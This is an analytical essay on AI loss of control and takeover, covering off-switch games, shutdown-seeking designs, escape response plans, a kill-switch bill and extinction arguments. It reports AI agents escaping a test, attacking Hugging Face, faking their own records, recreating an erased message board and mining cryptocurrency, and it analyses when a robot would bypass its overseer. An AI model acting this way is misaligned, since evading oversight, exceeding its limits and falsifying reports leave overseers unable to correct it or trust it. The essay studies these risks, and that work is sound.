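If the AI had an even chance of winning a fight, but would lose 10 per cent of what was at stake by fighting, it would settle for 40 per cent. People could keep up to 60 per cent, and both sides could be better off than if they fought. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 99 per cent and its loss from fighting fell to 1 per cent, it would want at least 98 per cent. The remaining 2 per cent of a vastly richer world might still make everyone comfortable.

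The deal would be hard to sustain, because an AI that expects to become stronger has an incentive to accept it now and renegotiate later, and people would have no stronger power to appeal to. They would need an AI that valued keeping its word, or many AI systems that all relied on the same property rules and would punish any that broke them. Even then, the rules might protect only the property that AI systems cared about.

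### Losing control with nothing escaping

In all these cases, either people remain in charge or an AI acts to gain its freedom. Bengio and colleagues use the term active loss of control for cases where AI systems undermine human control, for instance by evading oversight or resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, people rely so heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions that they can no longer direct what happens. This requires only AI that is useful enough for people to keep handing things over, whereas active loss requires an AI that is able and inclined to undermine control and that somebody has put in a position to do so.

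Some early evidence suggests that people over-rely on AI. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians became about 6 per cent worse at detecting tumours unaided, three months after they began using AI support. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. These are small effects on individuals, far short of a society losing its ability to govern itself, but doctors who lose the skill to work without AI are in a weak position to overrule it.

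Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the fullest account of how a whole society might lose control this way. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well because they depend on people. Firms make what people want because people earn money and spend it. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even harmful ideologies have needed living believers, so those that destroyed their followers tended to disappear too.

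AI that did all this work more cheaply would weaken each of these ties. A firm that insisted on human judgement would lose business to one that didn't, and a country that did the same might fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to oil-funded states, which depend less on taxing their citizens and can more easily ignore them. This could happen without any AI seeking power, even if every system did what its users asked.

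They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. The difference comes down to simple arithmetic:

human income = human share of output × total output

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year while the human share of output shrinks by 5 per cent a year. After 50 years, people are about nine times richer, but their share has fallen from 60 per cent to less than 5. This is relative disempowerment, and most people might be happy with it until they wanted something that whoever or whatever controlled the other 95 per cent of the economy did not. If the share shrank by 15 per cent a year instead, human income would fall every year even as the economy grew. That would lead to absolute disempowerment, in which people eventually can't afford necessities. Competition from AI for land and energy could make the shortfall worse by pushing up prices.

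Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing the AI economy and paying everyone an income would move the problem elsewhere rather than solve it. A government that relies on taxing its citizens needs their cooperation. If it paid them from taxes on AI instead, it would no longer need that cooperation and would have economic power over them, leaving them entirely dependent on its goodwill. Companies that profit from AI could also use their wealth to influence both the government and public opinion.

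This is a good reason to doubt that one institution can easily correct another, but it doesn't prove that none can. Some oil-rich countries are democracies, and voters who saw their influence slipping could act while they still had some. People with obedient and very capable AI advisers could also ask them how to avoid this problem. But even excellent advice might go unused, because each firm and country would have reason to wait for the others to follow it first.

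It is also unclear whether control would pass to machines. If AI systems obey their owners, the more likely result might be that a few owners gain the control everyone else loses, which is closer to the danger Davidson and colleagues describe. Kulveit and colleagues answer that machines would work too fast, and on too large a scale, for even the owners to supervise closely. That seems plausible for daily decisions but less convincing for large ones, since an owner who can't follow each trade can still order the firm to stop trading.

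*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted AI progress while people lose influence. The first step in these scenarios has also barely begun. Bengio and colleagues cite national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no clear effect of AI on total employment, though other research found falling employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI. Those studies cover earlier, weaker systems, so they are poor evidence about what happens once machines can do nearly everything.

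A gradual loss of control might end abruptly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes small disruptions that weaken society until one critical event brings catastrophe. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues likewise expect loss of control to emerge gradually, as models gain influence over social and economic life. If so, there may be no moment when anyone could say control had been lost, and no obvious time to raise the alarm.

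### Takeover, with and without survivors

A takeover means AI systems gain lasting power over humanity. They would have to be able to overcome any resistance people could organise and then prevent people from recovering. People would survive only if the AI systems had some reason to keep them alive, such as slight concern for them, or at least no strong reason to get rid of them.

The survivors' lives could vary widely. In Tegmark's zookeeper scenario, an AI keeps some people alive, and they feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. His benevolent dictator enforces strict rules that most people consider a good thing. His protector god increases human happiness while hiding so well that many people doubt it exists, so people would wrongly feel in control of their lives. Someone who cares mainly about happiness might prefer this to a human tyranny, but it might seem a disaster to anyone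 who thinks people should govern themselves.

The philosopher Leonard Dung defines permanent disempowerment as any condition in which humanity can never again determine its own future, and compares it with what people have done to chimpanzees. He thinks extinction is its most likely form. Conn's summary includes two scenarios in which machines replace people. In the "conquerors" scenario, machines get rid of humanity as a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources. In the "descendants" scenario, they allow people a graceful exit, and people regard them with pride, as parents regard a child more gifted than themselves.

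In most of the extinction scenarios that Stix and colleagues assessed, the AI resembles the conquerors. In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast by the AI Futures Project, an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030 because people are in its way, not because it hates them. Researchers disagree about whether any AI could do this or would have enough reason to.

Extinction could also follow from a slow loss of control. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell imagine a "production web", a network of automated companies that people can no longer steer. In the best case, people agree on how to shut the network down physically, then endure decades of economic hardship and possibly famine. Stix and colleagues estimate that this would cost $16.7 trillion, based on the fall in world output during the Great Depression, and say the figure is probably much too low. In the worst case, humanity dies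 out before it can organise a defence. The companies are equally dangerous in both cases, but in the first, people agree on a shutdown in time.

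## Could people switch it off, or could it be built to accept that?

In the milder ending of Critch and Russell's story, people survive because they can still shut the machines down. In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing also spoke of keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Switching off a program on one computer is easy. It is harder if the program has a reason to prevent it, if copies are running in places nobody knows about, or if hospitals and power stations have come to depend on the program. Some researchers are trying to design machines that would accept a shutdown. Others are planning what people could do about a machine that has already escaped human control.

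### You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead

Stuart Russell's standard example is a machine whose only aim is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch coffee once somebody has switched it off, so it has a reason to disable the switch beforehand. Staying on is an instrumental goal for this machine, as it was for Bostrom's paperclip machine. Conitzer (2026) quotes Russell's argument at length in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*.

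The trouble comes from the machine's certainty about its aim. If it is certain that it should fetch coffee, it concludes that anyone who reaches for the switch is making a mistake and that it has nothing to learn from them. Russell and three colleagues asked what would change if the machine were unsure of its aim.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a person and a robot. The robot's only aim is to do what is good for the person, but it doesn't know exactly what that is. The person knows, though she can't write it all down. The robot has an action in mind and moves first. It can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or announce its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch the robot off.

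Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to her and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. If she always judges correctly, the three choices are worth

act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

switch itself off: 0

wait for her decision: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because she will stop the action exactly when it would have hurt her. If she presses the switch, that shows the action was bad, so stopping doesn't set back the robot's goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfect judge is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the robot believes, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or hurt her.

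The switch has this effect only if her decision carries information about whether the action is good. Suppose lightning, rather than a person, would switch the robot off half the time, whether or not the action was good. Waiting would then be worth half of 2, or 1, and the robot would do better to act at once. The robot therefore has a reason to protect itself from lightning, but not from her.

### When the person makes mistakes

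People aren't perfect judges. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the robot's best choice for a person who sometimes gets it wrong. If she errs with probability *e*, she allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.4 × *e* × (−10) = 6 − 10*e*

Waiting is worth more than acting at once, which is worth 2, only while *e* is below 0.4. If she errs three times in ten, waiting is worth 3, so the robot still defers to her. If she errs half the time, waiting is worth only 1, and a robot that aims only to benefit her will act without waiting for her decision.

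The limit depends on how sure the robot is. Let *p* be its probability that the action is good, with the same +10 and −10 at stake. Acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and waiting is worth 10(*p* − *e*), so waiting beats acting when

*e* < 1 − *p*

The right-hand side is the robot's own estimate of the chance that the action is bad. So the robot lets her decide only if it estimates that she makes mistakes less often than it would by going ahead.

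| How sure the robot is that its action is good | Error rate at which it stops deferring |
|---|---|
| 60% | 40% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 99% | 1% |
| 100% | 0% |

A robot that is completely certain won't defer to anyone who might be wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a version where the person signals her preferences to the robot. If she is not perfectly rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is somewhat uncertain.

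Sometimes the robot would be right to ignore the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the toddler has very little idea what the car should do and the car can work that out well enough itself.

An overconfident machine may wrongly conclude that, like the car, it should bypass its overseer. Suppose a robot is 99 per cent sure that its action is right when the evidence justifies only 60 per cent, and its overseer errs 5 per cent of the time. The robot will bypass her because her error rate is higher than the 1 per cent chance it gives of being wrong itself. If a good action is worth 10 and a bad one −10, acting is really worth 2 on average, while waiting for her decision would have been worth 5.5. Bypassing her also means she can't correct the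 robot's mistake.

A robot has more reason to defer to people when a bad action would do more harm. If the harm would be 100 units instead of 10, a robot that is 99 per cent sure its action is good should defer to anyone who errs less than about 9 per cent of the time. But this protects people only if the robot recognises how bad the outcome could be.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want would be safe to switch off but useless. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot more uncertain than the evidence warranted was less valuable to its owner, and that the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. A company selling such robots would be under pressure to make them more confident.

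The right amount of uncertainty would not last either. A robot that keeps watching people learns what they want, and as it becomes surer, it has less reason to defer to them. If it learned correctly, this might be harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that in their game the person is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn the same thing elsewhere, it might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know, and only then decide whether to act. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore describes deference as depending on what information is available, as well as on the right amount of uncertainty.

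All of this assumes a machine that is trying to do what is good for people and knows that it may be wrong about what that is. Developers don't yet know how to make sure training produces one. If a reward-seeking model learns that somebody is about to switch it off, all it learns about its score is that it may not get one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also uncertain, but about how an automatic scorer worked. The game answers the strongest reading of Russell's coffee argument by showing that a capable machine need not resist shutdown, but it doesn't explain how to build such a machine.

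### Preferences with a gap in them

An older idea is to make the machine indifferent to being switched off, by adjusting its goals so that shutting down scores exactly as well as carrying on. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, earlier work on this approach found that, at best, the machine would be indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Indifference is also fragile. Someone indifferent between two holidays will choose whichever one comes with a free lunch, and a similarly small incentive could lead the machine to choose either option.

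The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a more robust version. His agent has preferences between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, but none between outcomes in which it runs for different lengths. In a one-day run, it would rather make six paperclips than five. But it has no preference between a one-day run that makes five paperclips and a ten-day run that makes fifty. Adding a sixth paperclip to the one-day run doesn't change this, because the agent doesn't rank the two runs against each other, even as equals.

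Suppose such an agent has a 50 per cent chance of being shut down after one day. It could tamper with the switch, which would cut that chance to 10 per cent but use up the materials for one paperclip.

| | Leave the switch alone | Tamper with it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of shutdown after one day | 50% | 10% |
| Paperclips if it runs for one day | 5 | 4 |
| Paperclips if it runs for ten days | 50 | 49 |
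| Average | 27.5 | 44.5 |

An ordinary paperclip machine tampers with the switch because doing so gives a better result on average. Thornley's agent compares one-day runs only with other one-day runs, and ten-day runs only with other ten-day runs. Tampering gives a worse result in both comparisons, so the agent leaves the switch alone. It doesn't need to know what people want or to respect their judgement, which is an advantage over the off-switch game.

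The main objection is that the gap in the agent's preferences may not last. Such an agent might swap a one-day run with six paperclips for a ten-day run with fifty, since it has nothing against the exchange, and then swap that for a one-day run with five, which it considers worse than what it started with. It could avoid this by remembering what it has already turned down, but some critics expect a capable system, or the people training it, to remove the weakness by filling the gap. Ordinary training also pushes towards filling it, because an agent that stops halfway through a job usually gets no reward, so training on long jobs would tend to teach a preference for staying on. Thornley and colleagues have trained small agents in simple simulated worlds to behave roughly as intended, but this is far from showing that the pattern would survive in a large language model.

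The agent's neutrality also has a drawback, because it won't put effort into keeping its switch working, just as it won't put effort into breaking it. If the quickest way to do a job happens to damage the switch, the agent needs some other reason to choose a slower way that doesn't.

### A machine that aims to be switched off

Another design makes shutdown the machine's goal. Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter discussed the possibility in 2016, and the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson developed it in *Shutdown-seeking AI*. In Conitzer's version, the AI's primary goal is to shut itself down, and its secondary goal is to do useful work if it can't. Alternatively, its developers could promise to switch it off once it has done a reasonable job.

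Conitzer imagines a safety valve that would make a machine shut itself down once its abilities reached a certain level. The design puts one sandbox inside another. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any system with worrying abilities could get out of it. Just outside it is a simple, reliable shutdown button, and the outer sandbox is as strong as the developers can make it. A system too weak to leave the inner sandbox carries on with its work, but one strong enough to leave presses the button and shuts itself down.

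A machine that wants to be off may cause trouble to get there, however. People are quickest to switch off a machine that frightens them, so an AI that couldn't reach the button might threaten somebody or do some damage. Conitzer lists several other ways it could go wrong:

- It might shut itself down by a method that destroys a great deal else.
- It might first create other powerful AI systems to make certain that it stayed off.
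- It might put off the shutdown while it rearranged the world to give its plan the best chance.
- It might gather power because it needed power to shut itself down.

Conitzer's answer is to make the button easier to reach than any of the alternatives. If manipulating people is a dangerous ability, the inner sandbox should contain a puzzle that requires the same ability and is easier than manipulating anyone. This is sensible, but developers would have to think of every dangerous ability in advance and rank its difficulty correctly. They could miss one, just as the experimenters with the ten-transistor circuit failed to foresee a radio.

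He also sets out what a proof of safety would have to assume:

1. For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is already enough to get out of the inner sandbox.
2. Developers will build and finish testing a system between those two levels before they build a dangerous one.
3. That system will leave the inner sandbox and press the button immediately.
4. The developers will then stop building stronger systems.

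If all four assumptions hold, nobody ever builds the dangerous system. Conitzer calls them strong and says the exercise is meant to show how hard a foolproof arrangement would be. The fourth looks the weakest. After a shutdown, the developers would own a very capable machine that refused to work, and the obvious commercial fix would be to strengthen the inner sandbox and switch the machine back on. In July 2026, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests within days of finding signs of a break-in.

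The third assumption is hard to meet because developers can't simply install a goal. Conitzer notes that a language model trained to complete every objective it receives might delay its shutdown until it had finished the secondary task too. This design also gives an AI a reason to practise escaping sandboxes, and that habit could carry over to places that have no button.

The machine could also cause harm by reaching the button after years of failing, because people might have come to depend on the machine by then. To make this less likely, Conitzer suggests puzzles that a system either solves at once or never solves.

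Still, he offers the shutdown goal as a backup to other precautions. Developers could add it to a system they had already tried to make safe, in case the system turned out more capable than they expected. A backup needs to help only some of the time, provided it doesn't add new danger. Nobody has tested whether a machine kept from reaching this goal would be more dangerous than one without it.

### What people could do after an escape

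If a system has already escaped, its designers' intentions for the off switch are of little use. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out a plan for that situation, but only for catastrophic cases, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It does not cover how to detect the escape or confirm that it was real.

The plan treats accidents and deliberate resistance differently. In an accident, many AI systems might interact too fast for people to follow, as trading programs do in a sudden market crash. For this, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers like those in stock exchanges and nuclear reactors. They are prepared in advance, stop everything automatically for a while, and are easy to reset. An AI that is deliberately resisting would adapt to a fixed cut-off, so the plan calls for increasingly severe steps. Each step is authorised at a higher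 level than the last and stays in place until somebody has verified that the threat is gone.

| Class | Against an AI that resists | Against a runaway accident | What the response itself could cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against it | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human checkpoints | Disruption at a single data centre at most |
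| 1 | Cutting networks and denying it computing power, with help from other countries | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks | Severe economic damage and possible collapse of supply chains |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production | Shutdowns across several countries at once | Loss of medical care, food and water, probably affecting billions |

These steps only contain the AI. People must then remove it before they restore what they cut off, or it will no longer be contained. OpenAI had a small version of this problem in July, when agents built a new message board soon after the company erased the first. A capable adversary might also leave dormant copies on ordinary people's devices. Gruetzemacher says that keeping the networks off and replacing the equipment would almost certainly work, but doubts that anyone would choose this unless the damage was already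 close to existential.

RAND, an American research organisation, looked at some of the drastic options in 2025. As Gruetzemacher describes the assessment, by a researcher named Vermeer, it considered three:

- **Other AI systems.** A "hunter/killer" AI would search for the rogue one and destroy it. "Digital vermin" would multiply across computers and compete with it for resources. Both are hypothetical, and Vermeer was unsure that the vermin could compete. Gruetzemacher adds that a hunter would probably need as much freedom as the AI it was hunting, so people might end up with two systems to worry about.
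- **Shutting down the internet.** Vermeer considered a complete global shutdown particularly difficult. A partial one would slow the AI down, but it could probably go on spreading elsewhere. Even a few days without digital networks could badly disrupt supply chains.
- **An electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear weapon exploded high above the Earth can disable electronics over a huge area. It would disable hospitals, water pumps and power grids along with the AI's computers.

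It is hard to imagine a government using either of the last two in time. The evidence would probably be uncertain, and the harm from acting would be immediate. A rough rule is that a drastic measure is worth taking if

*q* × *r* × *L* > *C*

where *q* is the probability that the threat is real, *r* is how much the measure reduces the chance of disaster if it is, *L* is the loss from the disaster and *C* is the cost of the measure. Suppose, with invented figures, that a shutdown would cost $1 trillion and halve the chance of a $100 trillion disaster. It would be worth ordering at any *q* above 2 per cent. But a government that always acted at 2 per cent would be wrong 49 times out of 50, and it would not get to make that mistake many times.

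Gruetzemacher's best proposal is to reduce *C* beforehand, through food reserves, spare power equipment and secure supplies of medicine. If these preparations cut the damage from the shutdown to a tenth, leaders would have good reason to act on weaker evidence. The preparations would also help in a war or a natural disaster, so the money would not be wasted if no AI ever escaped. He argues that they might also deter an AI from trying to take over, though this would only work on an AI that weighs its chances.

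He also proposes precautions that would make some escapes less damaging. Robots could stop working unless they regularly received an authorisation code from equipment under human control, and power stations could have physical switches that no software can override. The plan relies on limits that even a superintelligence can't get round. A physical switch is a good candidate, but codes are less certain because most cryptography depends on certain mathematical problems being hard, which people believe but have not proved.

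One country could not switch off an AI running on computers in twenty countries by itself. All twenty governments would have to cooperate, or some would have to act on others' territory without permission. Gruetzemacher names international coordination as one of the largest omissions in the plan.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a much more modest measure in the U.S. Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it and shut it down. They would also have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of them.

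After such an incident, the department could order a company to slow a system down or switch it off. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the department didn't answer within five days, that would count as a refusal. The company could also go to court. It would have to preserve the model's weights and records so that investigators could find out what had happened. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

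The bill's sponsors argue in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that no law currently requires developers to be able to intervene. They also say that the Commerce Department had to rely awkwardly on an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. A clear procedure with a right of appeal would be better for both the companies and the government.

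Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises the objection that a clever model might disable the switch or copy itself elsewhere first. That is a serious worry about future systems. The July attack exposed a more ordinary problem, which is that OpenAI could switch off its research model but didn't know for days that its own models were behind the attack. A switch is useful only if its owner knows when to use it, and the bill does much less about detection than about shutdown.

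The bill may well not have applied in July. An incident counts only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began in a test. The government could argue that the test stopped being structured once the agents left it, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) also describes the bill as covering only systems that companies offer to others, and most of the agents ran on a model OpenAI never planned to release. The bill's text is less clear. OpenAI might qualify through its commercial models, and the bill defines a covered system only by the cost of the computing power used to develop it, which must exceed $100 million. Congress could easily settle both questions by naming internal models and escapes from tests in the bill.

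The blogger thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, supports the bill but finds other weaknesses. A company earning billions from a model could afford $20 million a day, so court orders or other government powers would have to supply the real pressure. The bill applies to companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year, which, read literally, excludes every new model on its release day. The department could change the definitions by rule, and thezvi expects somebody to fix this gap.

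The remaining weakness, which has no such fix, is that once a company has published a model's weights, anyone can run a copy and the company can't switch the copies off. The bill deals with this by covering only companies that provide access to a model they or others host. A developer could therefore face stricter rules for a model it can shut down than for one it can't.

In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

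## Would escape end in human extinction?

Kill switches are a precaution against AI systems that would otherwise get beyond human control. The worst fear about such a system is that it would kill everyone. For an escape to end that way, six things would have to happen:

1. The system leaves its limits.
2. It persists, because people can't find it or can't remove it.
3. It gains resources, such as money, computers and factories.
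4. It gains more power than humanity can counter.
5. It has a reason to kill people, or kills them as a side effect of something else.
6. Nobody survives.

The probability of extinction by this route is

*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅ × *p*₆

where each *p* is the probability of one step if all the earlier ones have happened. If every step had an even chance, the result would be 1.6 per cent. If every step had a 90 per cent chance, it would be 53 per cent. People who disagree only moderately about each step can therefore disagree enormously about the outcome.

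Multiplying the probabilities of the separate steps can understate the risk. An AI that survives a determined search is probably good at many other things, so the later steps may be more likely than they look when considered alone. An AI also may not need to escape, since a company could give it money, computers and factories.

By late 2026, AI systems had taken only the early steps. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted outside their limits and persisted for some days, and Alibaba's ROME tried to gain resources by mining cryptocurrency. No known system has come close to overpowering humanity, so the case for the later steps rests mostly on argument.

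### If anyone builds it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the bleakest answer in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares is president, makes much the same argument more briefly. The argument is about superintelligence, not the agents of 2026.

The argument for extinction starts from the claim that developers can train a system to behave well without giving it the goals they intended. The next step is Bostrom's argument about instrumental goals, which MIRI illustrates with the chess program Stockfish. Stockfish takes its opponent's pieces without hatred, because that helps it win. A superintelligence with the wrong goal would treat people the same way if they tried to switch it off or change it.

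MIRI gives three reasons why people would die:

- They depend on air, water, sunlight and land, which the AI could use for something else.
- They could threaten the AI, if only by building a second superintelligence with different goals.
- The AI's factories could make the Earth uninhabitable, even if the AI had nothing to fear from people.

Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems use the world's resources for their own ends and don't care about people, "we tend to die as a side effect".

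A rough calculation shows how factories alone could do this. People currently use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If machines began at 20 terawatts and doubled their energy use every month, their waste heat would match the absorbed sunlight in about 13 months:

20 × 2^*n* = 120,000, so *n* ≈ 12.6

Life as we know it would not survive that. But the machines would need a vast source of energy other than sunlight, such as nuclear fusion, and factories that could build copies of themselves within a month. Nobody has built anything like either. MIRI expects a superintelligence to invent what it needs.

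To show why people would lose, MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and who think 10,000 times as fast as ordinary people. They would do about 200 years of thinking every week. Thinking is only part of research, though. If a share *b* of the work consists of waiting for experiments, deliveries and construction, and none of that can go any faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (*b* + (1 − *b*) / 10,000)

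With *b* at 10 per cent, the scientists would work only ten times as fast as people; at 1 per cent, they would work about 99 times as fast and make nearly two years' progress a week. MIRI accepts that such bottlenecks exist, but argues that fast thinkers would find ways to shrink them. They could plan each experiment as carefully as engineers plan a space probe, and work with very small machines or microbes, which are quicker to test. That seems right, but how much they could shrink the bottlenecks matters a great deal, because a tenfold advantage would leave people some time to respond and a 10,000-fold advantage would leave them almost none.

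MIRI's argument about goals is weaker. MIRI accepts that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would want, and compares the possible goals to lottery tickets, nearly all of which lose. This would be convincing if training picked goals at random, but developers train their systems on human writing and reward them for helping people. Training has produced plenty of unintended goals, but most are distortions of something people wanted, as with the agent that collected useless keys. MIRI would reply that a distorted goal could still be deadly, but its chance of letting people survive is not the same as that of a goal picked at random.

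A review in Lawfare calls the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Yudkowsky and Soares expect developers to have only one chance to get a superintelligence right, but weaker systems may fail in public before then and give people a reason to stop development.

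### A takeover from inside an AI company

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the July attack, has described a more gradual path, which goes through the company that built the agents and doesn't require an AI to invent new weapons.

| Step on the path | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agents keep a hidden deployment running inside an AI company | In July, agents got deep into OpenAI's research systems, but they hardly tried to hide from people |
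| They weaken the company's monitoring and draw in newer, more capable models | Some agents faked entries in their own records, and agents on another model used material left by earlier ones |
| The company hands over more and more of its work, including the development of new AI | Companies use AI in AI research, but people can still shut a model down |
| Governments and armed forces come to depend fully on the resulting systems | None |
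| The agents use that dependence to seize power | None |

This path would be easier for the agents because people, for ordinary commercial reasons, would supply the computers, train the better models and connect them to everything that matters. The agents would also not need to escape and pay for their own machines, a stage at which models often did poorly in 2025 tests of self-copying.

The largest gap in the evidence is whether the agents could recruit newer models. They could leave messages for them, but to recruit them reliably, they would have to influence the newer models' goals. Peter Salib's argument that an AI can't easily make a successor share its goals applies here too. In July the agents cooperated largely because they all faced the same test and expected the same scorer. Agents with different tasks, trained months apart, might share nothing comparable. Cotra could answer that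 similar training would give them similar motives, and the quick return of the message board after OpenAI erased it is some evidence for that.

The hidden deployment would also have to last until governments depended on AI, which could take years. In July, OpenAI shut down the main model within two weeks of the attack. That is only moderately comforting, because those agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, not the company's staff.

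Even without superintelligence, AI systems might be able to overcome people through numbers. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that systems with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and command more resources, and would then have the advantage if they coordinated. The ease of copying software strengthens this argument, but the copies would need enough computers to run on, and people own the computers. Sceptics mainly doubt that AI systems could turn ability and numbers into control of physical things.

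### What intelligence can't do alone

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. They set out this view in a 2025 essay and defended it in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They expect AI's effects to be profound but gradual, even if its abilities improve quickly.

Their main claim is that many steps separate an improvement in AI from its effects on society. Somebody has to turn a model into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to change. At each stage, people can decide what the system may do. Air traffic control in the United States still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. If governments are as slow to hand their essential work to AI, Cotra's path will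 take a long time.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to self-improvement. An AI that rewrites its own code may get better at planning a factory, but that doesn't give it a building permit, a supply of copper or the launch codes for a missile. It can't remove these external limits by improving its own design. Similarly, a superb chess program with only a king and a pawn will lose to a competent player with a full set of pieces.

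A capable AI might get access by persuading people to grant it. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. The software developer who refused to approve malicious code in AISI's test, despite pressure from Mythos 5, supports their prediction, but he is only one person. An AI might also not need to persuade people to act against their interests, because companies give agents passwords and money when they expect to profit from it.

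Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that keeping control of an AI doesn't require giving it the right goals, and "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The events of 2026 are some evidence against this, because OpenAI had the staff, the money and every reason to contain its agents, yet failed to notice for days what they were doing. The pair had also written that the risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. But the attack happened during a test, and the research model behind most of it was never meant for customers. Defences applied only at deployment would have come too late to protect Hugging Face.

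In another way the events fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view rather well. The missing defences were familiar ones, such as a properly sealed test environment and monitoring that is on by default. Hugging Face locked the intruders out, and the damage was limited. Nothing about the attack suggests that stopping it required a scientific breakthrough. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their position as a prescription as much as a prediction, so companies that neglect the defences don't refute it, but they do make it less reassuring, because unused defences can't stop an AI.

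The deeper disagreement is about how far AI's abilities can go. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, while MIRI takes it for granted that machines can far surpass people at everything that matters. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that and still expect permits, supply chains and armies to be obstacles, but these would protect people less well from a system that was also superhuman at getting round them.

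Academic writing on extinction has paid little attention to such obstacles. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers and found many bold claims about machines overtaking people, but few that considered infrastructure, politics or the power of the big technology companies. The criticism is fair, but their sample leaves out the books and online essays where people such as Yudkowsky make their case. They also collected the papers in September 2024, well before the incidents of 2026.

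### RAND tries to kill everyone

Suppose an AI did gain control of weapons or factories. Could it kill every last person? Researchers at RAND published a study of this in May 2025, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Its lead author was Michael Vermeer, who also assessed the drastic ways of stopping a rogue AI. He explains the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

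The team, made up of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. People seemed too numerous, adaptable and widely spread. The researchers then tried to disprove this hypothesis. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, disease or changes to the climate, not whether it would want to. A catastrophe that left a few thousand people alive didn't count, because a group of that size might eventually rebuild the population.

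**Nuclear war.** The world has more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. The team concluded that even if an AI launched all of them, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the cold that followed. There are too few warheads to make all farmland radioactive, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

**Disease.** A disease that infected everyone and killed 99.99 per cent of them would still leave 800,000 people:

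8 billion × (1 − 0.9999) = 800,000

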